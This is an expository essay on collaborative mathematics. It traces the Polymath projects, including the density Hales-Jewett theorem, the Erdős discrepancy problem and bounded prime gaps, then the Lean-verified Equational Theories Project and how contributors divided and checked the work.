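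Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes most of the proposal, including two of Gowers's reasons for thinking that having more people would help. One was that a larger group is more likely to get lucky. Suppose a problem needs a particular idea and each person has a 2 percent chance of having it. If those chances are independent, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of thirty people will have it. People who have read the same papers tend to try the same things, so the real advantage would be smaller.

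Gowers's other reason was that different people know different things. Someone may recognize that a speculative idea resembles a technique that has worked before, or know that a statement someone else hopes to prove is false. Nielsen added that a mathematician can spend days or weeks settling a small conjecture that the right person could settle in minutes, but finding that person is often just as much work. If the question is on a popular blog, that person may see it.

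The proposal came with twelve ground rules. Gowers asked for short comments and welcomed ideas that people had not fully thought through. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes a later guideline that the ideal comment should be a "quantum of progress". Gowers also asked people not to go away for two weeks and come back with a finished argument, unless the others agreed. In the best case, nobody would have to think very hard, because the group would act as a kind of "super-mathematician".

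Gowers hoped that people could break every big idea into a sequence of small ones, with each person contributing a small idea until the big one became obvious. This was much bolder than the argument from luck, because it meant dividing the work of having a single idea.

He expected some technical work to remain, and wanted people to present it as modules, short statements that others could use without understanding the proofs. However, a module is useful only once the group knows which statement it needs, and much of the discussion would be about deciding which one.

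Gowers did not expect the method to suit every problem. He looked for one of intermediate importance, because he doubted that people would share good ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, or that anyone would bother with a very minor problem.

### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

Timothy Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about a version of tic-tac-toe on boards with more than two dimensions. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) quotes his description of it as a solitaire game in which the player tries to lose.

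Each cell of an ordinary board has an address of two digits from 1 to 3, one for the row and one for the column. An n-dimensional board has 3ⁿ cells, each with an n-digit address. A line is the three cells you get by replacing one or more digits of an address with x, and then setting every x to 1, then to 2, then to 3. On the ordinary board, 1x gives the top row, 11, 12, 13, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, doesn't count, because one digit rises while the other falls.

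A player who wants to avoid lines can mark six of the nine cells: 12, 13, 21, 22, 31 and 33. Marking seven leaves only two empty cells, so at least one of the three rows must be full. On larger boards the player has many more cells to choose from but also many more lines to avoid. The theorem shows that the extra lines eventually matter more. For any fixed share of the board, even 1 percent, every set of cells that makes up at least that share contains a line if the board has enough dimensions. The theorem also covers boards with more than three cells along each side.

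Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, so the participants had an advantage over people working on an open conjecture, who may be trying to prove something false. The only known proof used advanced methods from ergodic theory, and Gowers wanted a more elementary one that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging objects. At first he limited the goal to boards with three cells along each side and to one approach he had in mind. A good explanation of why that approach could not work would also have counted as a success.

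### Six weeks of comments

The discussion, now known as Polymath1, opened on 1 February 2009. The first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia; Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona; and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (Mathematical Association of America, 2009). Nielsen counted nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments in the first week and saw few great leaps of insight in them. The participants followed up small leads, watched many ideas fail and slowly combined the ones that survived, roughly as Gowers had hoped.

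A few days into the project, Gowers wrote in a comment that "this process is to normal research as driving is to pushing a car". On 10 March, less than six weeks after the first comments, he announced that the problem was probably solved. Nielsen (2009) reported in *The Polymath project* that the participants seemed to have proved the full theorem, by a different route from the one Gowers had proposed.

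In March the group had a convincing outline. According to Polymath's retrospective, the formal write-up took closer to six months than six weeks. The argument was scattered over hundreds of comments, and someone had to collect the pieces and make them fit together. As in Brooks's software schedules, producing the parts took less time than assembling and checking them.

The discussion also needed a lot of management. Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions* studied how the participants adapted the blog to their needs. Comments appeared chronologically, but mathematical arguments branch, so participants began to label separate lines of discussion. After several debates and a poll, Gowers divided the work among threads on his blog and Tao's. He and Tao gave each thread its own block of a hundred comment numbers, so that people could refer to an earlier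 comment by number, whichever thread it was in. Nielsen set up a wiki for background material, and participants kept writing summaries for those who had fallen behind.

Participants in Polymath1 could easily fall behind. The Mathematical Association of America reported 800 substantive comments and 170,000 words, or more than 4,000 words of mathematics per day. Nielsen had noticed the problem after one week. He compared Polymath1 with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against a large public team. A newcomer to the game needed only the current position and an analysis that one player kept up to date, whereas a newcomer to Polymath1 had to work out which of several hundred comments still mattered.

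### Six people or two dozen

Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but said the number had settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Scientific American reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Nielsen counted about 14 people who made substantive contributions in the first week, and after seven weeks he found 23 in the participants' timeline of notable contributions. According to the Mathematical Association of America, more than two dozen people wrote the 800 comments.

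These counts are compatible because they measure different things. Twenty-three people may each have supplied something worth recording even if six of them wrote most of the argument. Nielsen warned that the timeline was a limited guide because its editors had to decide what was notable. Tao led the effort to compile it, so one of the most active participants had considerable influence over who appears. None of the counts include people who only read the comments, or who saved the others a lot of work by pointing out a mistake that nobody recorded.

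The choice of problem also limited the number of participants. Gowers acknowledged beforehand that many potential contributors would know too little combinatorics to take part. Barany adds that people who didn't already follow mathematics blogs were unlikely to hear of the project before it was over. Later projects did attract amateurs, including a teacher, a priest and someone with a doctorate in mathematics who worked in computing. Gowers told Scientific American that their contributions were useful.

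### More people and more posts

After the first Polymath project, mathematicians started fifteen more, most of which never produced a peer-reviewed paper. A later statistical analysis covered five that did. Each had between 57 and 199 contributors and between 545 and 3,363 posts. In four of them, the most active 10 percent of contributors wrote about 80 percent of the posts. In Polymath4, the most active 20 percent wrote that share.

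The researchers also compared the number of posts each day with the number of participants. Across all five projects, posts grew as the number of participants to the power 1.46, so twice as many participants would write about 2.75 times as many posts, or 38 percent more per person. Researchers have found a similar pattern in software projects. The most active contributors also wrote more on days when many occasional contributors were present. The researchers concluded that occasional contributors make the most active ones more productive.

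The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Suppose five people write two posts each on an ordinary day. Then someone finds a promising approach, and the next day ten people write three posts each. The number of people has doubled and the number of posts has tripled, from ten to thirty, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.58. But the new approach attracted the extra people and also gave everyone more to say, so this pattern can arise without people making each other more productive. The researchers averaged the daily counts over a week, which smooths out a single busy day but not a burst of activity that lasts two weeks.

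They also found that very active contributors mostly replied to one another, as did occasional contributors, in both cases more often than chance would predict. If occasional contributors were directly stimulating the very active ones, one would expect more replies between the two groups. The effect could still be indirect, for example if people write more when they know they have an audience.

The number of posts in a discussion does not measure its progress. A wrong proof may lead to a dozen posts before everyone agrees on what is wrong with it, and one good comment may end a discussion that would otherwise have gone on for days. CrowdMath, a programme inspired by Polymath, has invited people to work together on unsolved problems since 2016. In a dataset of its discussions, *CrowdMath* (2026) labels posts by what they do. Some complete a proof or contribute to one, while others ask a question,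 answer one or claim a proof that contains a serious error.

To study who introduced new ideas, researchers compared the mathematical terms in each post from the five projects with a dictionary of about 25,000 concepts. A post scored highly if it differed from earlier posts but resembled later ones. The researchers called the top-scoring quarter of posts innovative and checked whether each group of contributors had written a larger share of these than of all posts.

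| Project | Problem | Growth exponent | Who introduced more new ideas than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Density Hales-Jewett theorem | 1.30 | The most active contributors |
| Polymath4 | Finding prime numbers quickly | 1.22 | The most active contributors |
| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 1.46 | Occasional contributors |
| Polymath8 | Gaps between primes | 1.65 | The most active contributors |
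| Polymath15 | A constant related to the Riemann hypothesis | 1.50 | The next most active group |

The people who wrote the most were not always the main source of new ideas, even after adjusting for how much they wrote. But the measure records only whether other people took up a subject, not whether the subject led anywhere. A famous mathematician's suggestion may score well because many people respond to it, and an appealing idea that leads nowhere also scores well.

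### Leaders and breakthroughs

Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur, who research how people work together online, studied Polymath1 and found that a small percentage of users created most of the content, but almost every user contributed something highly influential. They also concluded that leadership was important to the project's success.

According to Barany, participants worried early on that good ideas would get lost among the rest. He thinks Gowers and Tao largely prevented this by commenting often on what seemed promising. Their assessments strongly influenced what everyone else worked on, and one participant complained cheerfully that it was hard to keep up with the "pair of powerhouses". Some of Gowers's influence came from the software, which let only him open new threads on his blog or edit other people's comments. But judging which of two half-formed arguments deserves another week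 of work takes mathematical knowledge, while comment numbers and summaries are useful whoever writes them.

In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the Polymath projects with "mini-polymaths", in which volunteers used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Mini-polymath participants knew that a solution existed and did not require advanced mathematics. According to Polymath's retrospective, they always found it within 48 hours. Dozens of people took part in both kinds of project, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

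A few people dominated the research projects much more than the Olympiad ones. One likely reason is that research requires more background knowledge. Duration may be another, because in a project that lasts for months, the most committed members can write hundreds of posts while others drift away. A two-day project leaves little time for such a gap to develop.

Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether algorithms or people could pick out breakthroughs from the comments. They trained algorithms to distinguish comments that participants had marked as highlights from other comments. The algorithms did clearly better than simple baselines, but were less accurate than at telling research comments from Olympiad ones, where they were right about 90 percent of the time. Graduate students in applied mathematics recognized highlights about as well as the best algorithms. The wording of a comment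 was a better clue than the reactions that followed it.

The test suggests that recognizing a good idea was itself skilled work, though it doesn't show that Gowers or Tao would have struggled, because the students were not specialists in the problems. Polymath participants could often check quickly whether a small step was correct, but a correct step, unlike a click from Simon's safe, could lead nowhere. Somebody who understood the problem had to read nearly everything to find the useful steps, so each additional contributor gave that person more to read.

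Kloumann and colleagues note that the rules encouraged quick, incremental comments, while mathematicians more often think alone for long periods. This may have made the collaboration less natural. Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that Polymath1's success was "a bit of a perfect storm", because it came when people were experimenting with new ways to communicate online.

### Projects that stalled

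Several later projects began with as much activity as Polymath1 and then stopped. Polymath's retrospective describes a common pattern in which the first promising ideas ran into obstacles nobody could overcome, and then too few people were paying attention to keep the discussion going. Barany, writing in 2010, also thought the later projects had depended on keeping enough managers and contributors involved. The two causes are hard to separate because a lack of progress may make people leave, and losing the person with the right idea may prevent progress.

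Some Polymath projects that fell short of their goals still produced something useful. Polymath4 looked for a faster way to find primes without relying on chance. Its participants failed to beat the best known method but published a modest partial result. Polymath7 never solved its problem, about where the hottest point of a triangular plate ends up, but a separate paper used some of its ideas. Mathematicians also used the format and the Polymath wiki to examine a claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. The argument was already written, so the group only had to look for mistakes. They agreed that the errors they found probably could not be repaired.

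The best example is Polymath5, which worked on a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős had asked about sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step size d, one can add up every dth term, starting with term d and stopping anywhere. The discrepancy of the sequence is the size of the largest total, positive or negative, that can be reached this way. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the total never exceeds 1 with a step of 1, but with a step of 2 every term is −1, so the total grows in size without limit. Erdős conjectured that every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has totals that grow beyond any limit.

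Calculation could not settle the question, because the totals can grow extremely slowly. *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (Tao, 2015) cites a sequence of 1,160 terms whose discrepancy is only 2. A computer search showed that every longer sequence has a higher discrepancy. Researchers had also found a sequence of 130,000 terms with a discrepancy of 3.

Polymath5 did not prove the conjecture, but its participants showed that it was enough to study a much more orderly kind of sequence. In a completely multiplicative sequence, the term at position m × n is always the product of the terms at m and n. If terms 2 and 3 are both −1, for example, term 6 must be +1. Writing f(n) for the nth term,

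f(d) + f(2d) + … + f(nd) = f(d) × (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))

Since f(d) is +1 or −1, the total with a step of d has the same size as the total with a step of 1, so anyone studying such a sequence can ignore the other step sizes. The participants' actual result was more technical. It allowed the terms to be any complex numbers of size 1 and concerned the average over a random choice of sequence, but it covered all of Erdős's question.

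They also found an argument that dealt with one troublesome family of these sequences, those that closely resemble a repeating pattern. In a simple example, the nth term depends on what remains after dividing n by 3 as many times as possible. If the result is one more than a multiple of 3, the term is +1, and otherwise it is −1. The totals in this sequence grow without limit, but so slowly that they first reach 7 at term 1,093.

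The remaining step was to show that any exception to the conjecture would have to belong to this family. In 2015 Tao was studying how nearby terms of a multiplicative sequence can be related, and a reader of his blog commented that this work might be connected to the Erdős problem. Tao realized that the Elliott conjecture, an unproved statement about such relations, would supply the missing step. He then proved an averaged version of it, which was enough, and submitted a proof of Erdős's full conjecture in September. Two of the proof's three ingredients came from Polymath5. Tao took the reduction to multiplicative sequences from the project's website and extended Polymath5's argument about the imitators of repeating patterns. *Beyond the Erdős discrepancy problem in function fields* (2022) likewise credits the reduction to Polymath5 and the proof of the remaining case to Tao.

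Polymath5's reduction was like one of the watchmaker Hora's stable units, because it remained sound after the project stopped and Tao could build on it years later. Tao had taken part in Polymath5 himself, but the reduction was public, so any other mathematician who had proved his theorem could have used it in the same way. A larger Polymath5 might not have solved the problem, since Tao's theorem relied on other mathematicians' recent results about multiplicative sequences, which the participants would have had to discover first or work around.

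## Polymath8 and the gaps between primes

Polymath8 began in 2013 with a finished proof, and its participants mainly wanted to improve one number in it. The participants in Polymath5 had been looking for a proof that nobody had found.

Yitang Zhang, a mathematician who had published little in the field for over a decade, announced a proof in May 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and the average gap between them grows without limit. Among numbers with a billion digits, the average gap is about 2.3 billion, yet Zhang's theorem guarantees that pairs within 70 million of each other continue to appear however large the numbers get. The twin prime conjecture, still unproved, states that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do.

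Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, traces Zhang's proof to a method that the number theorists Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım developed in 2005, and to results from the 1980s about how evenly primes are distributed. Zhang modified both so that he could combine them.

### Tuples and sieves

Zhang's bound came from an admissible tuple, a list of whole numbers with no obvious obstacle to all of them becoming prime when the same number n is added to each. Polymath's retrospective gives (0, 2, 6) as an example. Adding 5 to these numbers gives 5, 7 and 11, and adding 11 gives 11, 13 and 17. The tuple (0, 2, 4) is not admissible, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3, so all three are prime only when they are 3, 5 and 7.

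The exact condition is that, for every prime p, the numbers in the tuple miss at least one possible remainder on division by p. When divided by 3, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 leave every possible remainder (0, 2 and 1), while 0, 2 and 6 leave only 0 and 2.

Nobody has proved that n, n + 2 and n + 6 are all prime infinitely often. Zhang proved something weaker about much longer tuples. If an admissible tuple has 3,500,000 numbers, then for infinitely many n, adding n to each of them gives at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the first and last numbers in the tuple. Zhang used a tuple of consecutive primes spanning at most 70,000,000, so that distance became his bound.

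Mathematicians use a sieve to show that a tuple produces two primes. They give more weight to values of n that are more likely to produce primes, then calculate the weighted average number of primes. If the average is more than 1, some n must produce at least two.

The calculation depends on how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders. Nearly all primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, for example, and in the long run about a quarter end in each. For primes up to X, mathematicians could prove that the spread is even for most divisors up to X^θ, as long as θ was less than ½. In Green's simplified account, the weighted average for a tuple of k numbers is

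average = 2θ / (1 + 1/√k)²

If θ is ½, the average stays below 1 however long the tuple is. If θ is 0.51, a tuple of about 10,100 numbers is enough to raise the average above 1, and if θ is 0.52, about 2,550 numbers are enough. Zhang got only slightly past ½, and only for divisors without large prime factors, so he needed a very long tuple.

### Three groups, then five

Within weeks of the announcement, mathematicians were lowering Zhang's bound online. They started with the width of his tuple, which they could improve after reading only the first two pages of his paper. At the end of May, Scott Morrison announced on a blog that he had lowered the bound to 59,470,640 with the help of a computer, and others posted further improvements in the comments. Tao had planned to spend a few minutes on the problem, but he kept coming back because ten minutes of work could set a world record. He and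 others soon proposed turning the discussion into a Polymath project.

The work first split into three parts: finding narrow tuples, reducing k, the number of elements a tuple needed, and reading the rest of Zhang's paper. By the second week of June, a few participants had finished reading and learned that Zhang's result about remainders rested on three estimates, which he called Type I, Type II and Type III. The project now had five groups.

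| Group | Task | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and II | Improve two of Zhang's estimates | Stronger estimates |
| Type III | Improve the third, which used more unusual methods | A stronger estimate |
| Combination | Put the three estimates together | A stronger result about remainders |
| Sieve | Turn that result into a tuple size | A smaller k |
| Tuples | Find the narrowest admissible tuple with k numbers | A smaller bound |

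Tao compared this to a factory production line. Each improvement had to pass through the groups in order, so in Thompson's terms the groups were sequentially interdependent. But all five could work at the same time, because each could start from the latest result of the group before it and look for a better way to use it. The groups also needed very little information from each other. The people looking for tuples, for example, needed to know only k. Andrew Sutherland of MIT knew little about Zhang's techniques, but joined because he had experience with similar computer searches and saw that finding narrow tuples was essentially a self-contained problem.

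### Following one improvement down the line

By the end of June the participants had strengthened the Type II and Type III estimates enough that the Type I estimates were the only major bottleneck. Over the next few weeks they found several ways to improve the Type I estimates, which they combined with the other two to get a stronger result about remainders. The sieve converted this result into a k of 632, down from just under 1,000 at the end of June. The narrowest known admissible tuple with 632 numbers was 4,680 wide, so infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 4,680. The first phase of the project ended with this bound, after about three months of intense work.

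By then, a database and short programs had replaced most of the manual handovers. Sutherland maintained an online database of the narrowest known tuple for each k up to 5,000, so anyone could look up the bound for a given k. A few lines of code in Maple, a mathematics program, converted a result about remainders into a value of k, and a few more found the best way to combine the three estimates. Anyone who improved an estimate could therefore quickly see how much the improvement lowered the bound.

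The groups could not ignore one another completely. When k fell to around 6,000, a previously negligible error term in the sieve became significant. János Pintz, one of the inventors of the 2005 method, had been following the project from outside and found a way to almost eliminate the error, which brought k down to about 5,000. Wouter Castryck, who worked on tuples, was disappointed when k became so small that nobody needed his group's computational methods any more.

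Other outsiders contributed too. Thomas Engelsma shared a database of narrow tuples that he had computed more than ten years earlier. Four mathematicians who had worked on similar problems, among them Philippe Michel and Emmanuel Kowalski, contributed a simpler and stronger approach to the Type III estimates. Michel thought they would never have made such a technical improvement public without the project, and would probably have forgotten it. When participants used Bessel functions to optimize one part of the sieve, a reader soon pointed out that other mathematicians had already solved the same problem.

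### Putting the argument together

The participants divided the write-up into sections and worked on several at once in a shared folder. The first full version was 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's paper, which surprised Tao. During the research, no participant had needed to hold the whole argument in mind, because each could rely on results from the other groups. Tao estimated that the project had perhaps a dozen or two active participants, although many more people followed it.

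Checking the paper was harder to divide than the research. Participants could contribute without reading everything, but someone had to check that the parts were correct and fitted together. Castryck admitted that he had not understood every detail, which made him uncomfortable as a co-author. Kowalski felt responsible for the whole text, so he read it line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found only one minor mathematical mistake, but the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought that a paper of this length could have serious errors if people wrote its sections independently, did not fully understand every part, and had no one like Tao to guide them.

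### Maynard's new sieve

In October 2013, while the participants were proofreading the paper, James Maynard, working alone, announced a bound of 700, which he soon lowered to 600. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions, though without the same numerical results.

The older sieve chose the weight of each n by looking at the divisors of a single large number, the product of all the numbers that the tuple produces from n. Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, let the weight depend on the divisors of each of those numbers separately. This gave him many more possible weights to choose from. With the new sieve, the weighted average number of primes is

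average = θM / 2

where M measures how well the best possible weights work for a tuple of k numbers. The same formula describes the older sieve if M is 4/(1 + 1/√k)², which is always less than 4. With Maynard's weights, M grows without limit as the tuple gets longer.

Since mathematicians already knew that θ could be as close to ½ as they liked, Maynard only needed M to be greater than 4. He showed that it was for a tuple of 105 numbers, and the narrowest known tuple of that size was 600 wide. He therefore did not need to go beyond ½, which had been the most difficult and original part of Zhang's proof. For this bound, he did not need the work of three of the five Polymath groups, the two that improved the estimates and the one that combined them. He did use the tuples group's work, taking his list of 105 numbers from Sutherland's website, where anyone could look it up without knowing which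 sieve it was for.

### From 600 to 246

Maynard and Tao agreed to publish separately and then work together on a second phase, Polymath8b. Maynard knew he had not found the best bound his method could give. The obvious plan was to combine his sieve with the estimates from the first phase. This proved difficult for pairs of primes, but the estimates helped with bounds for larger groups.

The participants instead looked for better weights. Maynard's program tested weights based on polynomials. They made it more efficient and ran it on more powerful computers, which lowered the bound from 600 to 300. Pace Nielsen had mostly asked questions and corrected minor errors until Maynard sent him some of his original code, and he then became an active contributor.

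The Polymath8b participants could narrow the tuple by removing numbers from it, as long as M stayed above 4. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) lists the values they obtained. With 53 numbers, their best weights showed only that M was at least 3.986. With 54, they showed that it was at least 4.002, which was enough.

They also worked on a version of the problem that assumed an unproved conjecture about remainders. This version required a similar quantity for tuples of four numbers to exceed 2, but for weeks they could only raise it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. Then they found what they called the epsilon trick, which allowed a slightly wider range of weights but made the quantity they were trying to maximize slightly worse. Overall, the trick raised the value to 2.018.

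Some of these new techniques also helped with the bound that didn't depend on the conjecture. After about eight months, the participants had lowered it to 246. Going further seemed to require an enormous amount of computation, so they stopped.

### How the new method emerged

In the first phase, the participants made Zhang's bound about 15,000 times smaller in three months by improving each step of his method. Maynard and Tao changed the method, using a sieve that made several of its five steps unnecessary. Someone trying to improve one of those steps would have been unlikely to find that sieve. The project's goal may also have discouraged a search for alternatives, since participants could nearly always get a quick reward by improving the existing method a little.

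Still, the new sieve didn't depend on one exceptional person. Maynard and Tao found it at about the same time, and Maynard noted that Atle Selberg had suggested similar weights in earlier work on twin primes. Goldston and Yıldırım had also tried a more restricted version. Both Maynard and Tao knew the group's work, since Tao was leading the project and Maynard had read several of its posts while studying Zhang's proof. It is unclear how much these discussions helped either of them. The group also found the epsilon trick, a smaller change to the sieve but more than a numerical adjustment.

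Before the project began, some people worried that such a prominent collaboration would discourage others from working on the subject. Tao later thought it had not, because many other papers on prime gaps had appeared. But Maynard's experience partly supports the worry. He had intended to avoid anything too close to Polymath8 so as not to compete with it, and he found his new method when he returned to ideas from several months earlier. If he had kept to his intention, Tao would probably still have developed the sieve, but the bound of 600 might have taken longer.

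### The record since 2014

The bound of 246 stood until August 2026, when Stadlmann's *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered it to 240 by combining Maynard's approach with newer results about remainders, which Polymath8b had found difficult. Stadlmann had worked on it for about two years, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026). Lewulis reports that another mathematician, Hanxin Zhang, reached the same bound in a preprint at about the same time.

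Stadlmann's method had room for improvement. She needed polynomials of degree at most 21, while Polymath8b had used degrees up to 27 to reach 246. Within three days of her announcement, researchers at the company Axiom Math used her ideas and an automated theorem-proving system to lower the bound to 212. Chip.pl reports that mathematicians thought she could have come close to 212 herself with more time and computing power. She had published sooner than planned, partly because of rumours that OpenAI was working on a similar problem.

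OpenAI then announced a bound of 186, which the statistician Weijie Su had obtained with the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Su told the journalist 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that he had first reached 240 on 15 August, before Stadlmann's paper appeared. He reached 188 soon afterwards, and the last step to 186 took the most work. If Su's dates are right, his progress did not depend on Stadlmann's paper, although he too was extending the sieve that Maynard and Tao had developed. He did not consider 186 a major mathematical breakthrough and said that number theorists should judge the technical details. Anthropic had meanwhile announced a bound of 188. The manuscript *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026), which GPT-6 Astra wrote at a mathematician's prompting, claims an even smaller bound.

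## Mathematics divided among contributors and checked by machine

Kowalski's line-by-line check of the first Polymath8 paper missed a few mistakes, which the journal's referees then found. Referees may be unable to fully check longer proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

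A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. In Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, the user writes a statement and its proof in a programming language. Lean translates both into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. The kernel rejects a wrong step regardless of who wrote it or how they found the proof.

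### What people still have to check

A project that uses Lean can accept a stranger's proof without anyone else reading it. Someone still has to read the statement being proved, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes what the user typed. If a contributor means a − (b − c) but types (a − b) − c, Lean will accept a valid proof of a statement the contributor didn't intend.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes other limits of machine checking in a project with more than fifty contributors. The kernel can have bugs, though these are rare. Lean also lets users add results to its stock of known theorems unchecked, so the team replayed all the proofs from scratch and ran a second checker. They also banned a proof command that relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. But nobody had formally verified the scripts that ran these tests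 or the ones that listed the open questions, so an indexing error could have led contributors to work on many false conjectures.

### Four thousand laws and 22 million questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024, tested this way of working on an algebra problem suited to many contributors. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. An equational law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements. The commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, holds if ◇ is addition of whole numbers but fails if it is subtraction.

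One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. There are 4,694 different laws that use ◇ at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, which gives 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. In the Polymath projects, human moderators had to review and combine the contributions, and Bolan and colleagues thought this clearly could not work for millions of statements.

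A contributor can show that an implication is false by finding one magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. For example, take the magma with elements 0 and 1 in which a ◇ b is always a. Then x ◇ x = x holds for both elements, but 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1, so the law x ◇ x = x does not imply the commutative law.

A single magma can settle many questions. If it obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694, then none of the 1,000 implies any of the 3,694, which answers 3,694,000 questions. A computer search through all the magmas with up to four elements, about 4.3 billion of them, found 524 that together refute 13.6 million implications. The search could not continue to five elements, because there are about 300 million billion magmas of that size.

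On 27 September 2024, Carlini told the other participants that he thought he had counterexamples for more than 60 percent of the cases (*Resolving >60% of cases with non-implications automatically*, 2024). He said that he wasn't a mathematician and didn't know how to put them into Lean, and suggested that someone else could. One person could find a magma and another could write the Lean proof because the magma's multiplication table contains everything needed to write it.

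To prove that one law implies another, someone has to derive the second from the first. Take the law x = y ◇ z. With y and z fixed, setting x to any two elements a and b gives a = y ◇ z and b = y ◇ z, so a = b. A magma that obeys this law therefore has at most one element, and every other law holds in it. Contributors could also search for such derivations with automated theorem provers and then convert the output into Lean.

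Contributors could derive most of the answers from other answers. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. In a chain of ten laws where each implies the next, nine proofs are enough to establish 45 implications. Each law also has a dual, in which every product is written in reverse order. If one law implies another, its dual implies the other's dual, so one proof often answers two questions.

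| | Total, counting each law with itself | Proved directly in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| True implications | 8,178,279 | 10,657 |
| False implications | 13,855,357 | 586,925 |

Lean would have taken too long to process all 22 million results as separate theorems, so the team used other programs to work out the remaining answers from the ones in the table's last column. Those steps are simple, but Lean did not check them.

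The headline number also makes the mathematics look more varied than it was. Of the laws, 1,496 hold only in structures with at most one element, such as x = y ◇ z. Each of these implies all 4,694 laws, and together they account for about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications.

### Claiming a task

Contributors discussed ideas in an online chat forum, and the organizers turned those ideas into tasks on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone could claim a task by leaving a comment, and a script let only one person hold each task at a time. Contributors who got stuck could give a task back. When someone submitted a proof, automatic checks compiled the whole project and tested the proof before a maintainer reviewed the code and added it to the shared collection. A project board showed who was working on what, and scripts moved each task on the board from stage to stage.

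A separate dashboard counted how many implications the group had resolved, conjectured or not yet worked on. It took its data from the Lean files and updated whenever they changed. Another tool let people enter a multiplication table and see which laws it satisfied. If the table settled an open question, the tool displayed instructions for submitting it.

These arrangements let contributors specialize in one method without understanding the others. For example, some people looked for magmas of the form x ◇ y = ax + by, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. Taking p = 11, a = 1 and b = 7 gives a magma that obeys the law x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y) but not x = x ◇ x. Searching for such numbers requires no knowledge of how theorem provers work. The organizers also welcomed methods they had not planned for, and one useful theory came from a contributor who joined later.

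The maintainers needed a much wider view. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior researchers of a large experiment, who must understand both the overall aim and much of the technical detail. They wrote the basic definitions, created tasks, reviewed code and helped people finish proofs. The project began with too few maintainers, which led to some poor design choices. For instance, contributors built their own theory of free magmas before anyone realized that Lean's main library already had one. By then the team thought switching would take too much effort.

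Tao (2025) reported in April that contributors had claimed several sections of the project's paper in the same way, but that nobody had yet claimed the one about finite magmas.

### Blueprints and the Busy Beaver

The system of claims came from an earlier project to put a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean. The conjecture is about sets whose members produce unusually few different sums when added together. Mathematicians had already proved it, so the organizers could begin with a blueprint. This document, written in ordinary mathematical language, breaks the proof into definitions and small lemmas, sketches each argument and shows which parts depend on which.

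A contributor to that project could prove one lemma in Lean while someone else proved another that relied on it, because the blueprint already stated both. Like Gertrude Blanch's worksheets for the New York computers, the blueprint allowed people to work on small steps of a plan they had not made. But Tao posted the lists of tasks and recorded who had claimed each one himself, which took a lot of time. The team also spent the first few days deciding how to express Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in Lean, whereas people could start work on the Equational Theories Project once someone had defined a magma.

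There was no existing proof of the 22 million implications to divide up, so contributors wrote the blueprint as they went along, mostly to record methods after someone had found them. For the hardest cases, they used it more as in the earlier project, refining the written argument and the Lean code together.

The Busy Beaver Challenge also started without a finished proof. It concerned Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that follow a fixed list of rules and either stop or run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a five-state machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. According to Bolan and colleagues, volunteers established that the number is 47,176,870 by analysing about 180 million machines. They checked the analysis with programs in several languages and wrote the final proof in Coq, another proof assistant.

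The volunteers could analyze each machine separately, so this work had pooled interdependence. But they could not claim the number until they had decided every machine, since a single undecided one might have stopped after a longer run. An unfinished map of implications is more useful, because each answer in it is valid without the others.

### The cases that resisted

The Equational Theories Project moved quickly at first, and by 16 October 2024 only 362 of the 22 million implications were still unknown. The group did not finish proving everything in Lean until 14 April 2025, so the last 0.002 percent took most of the time.

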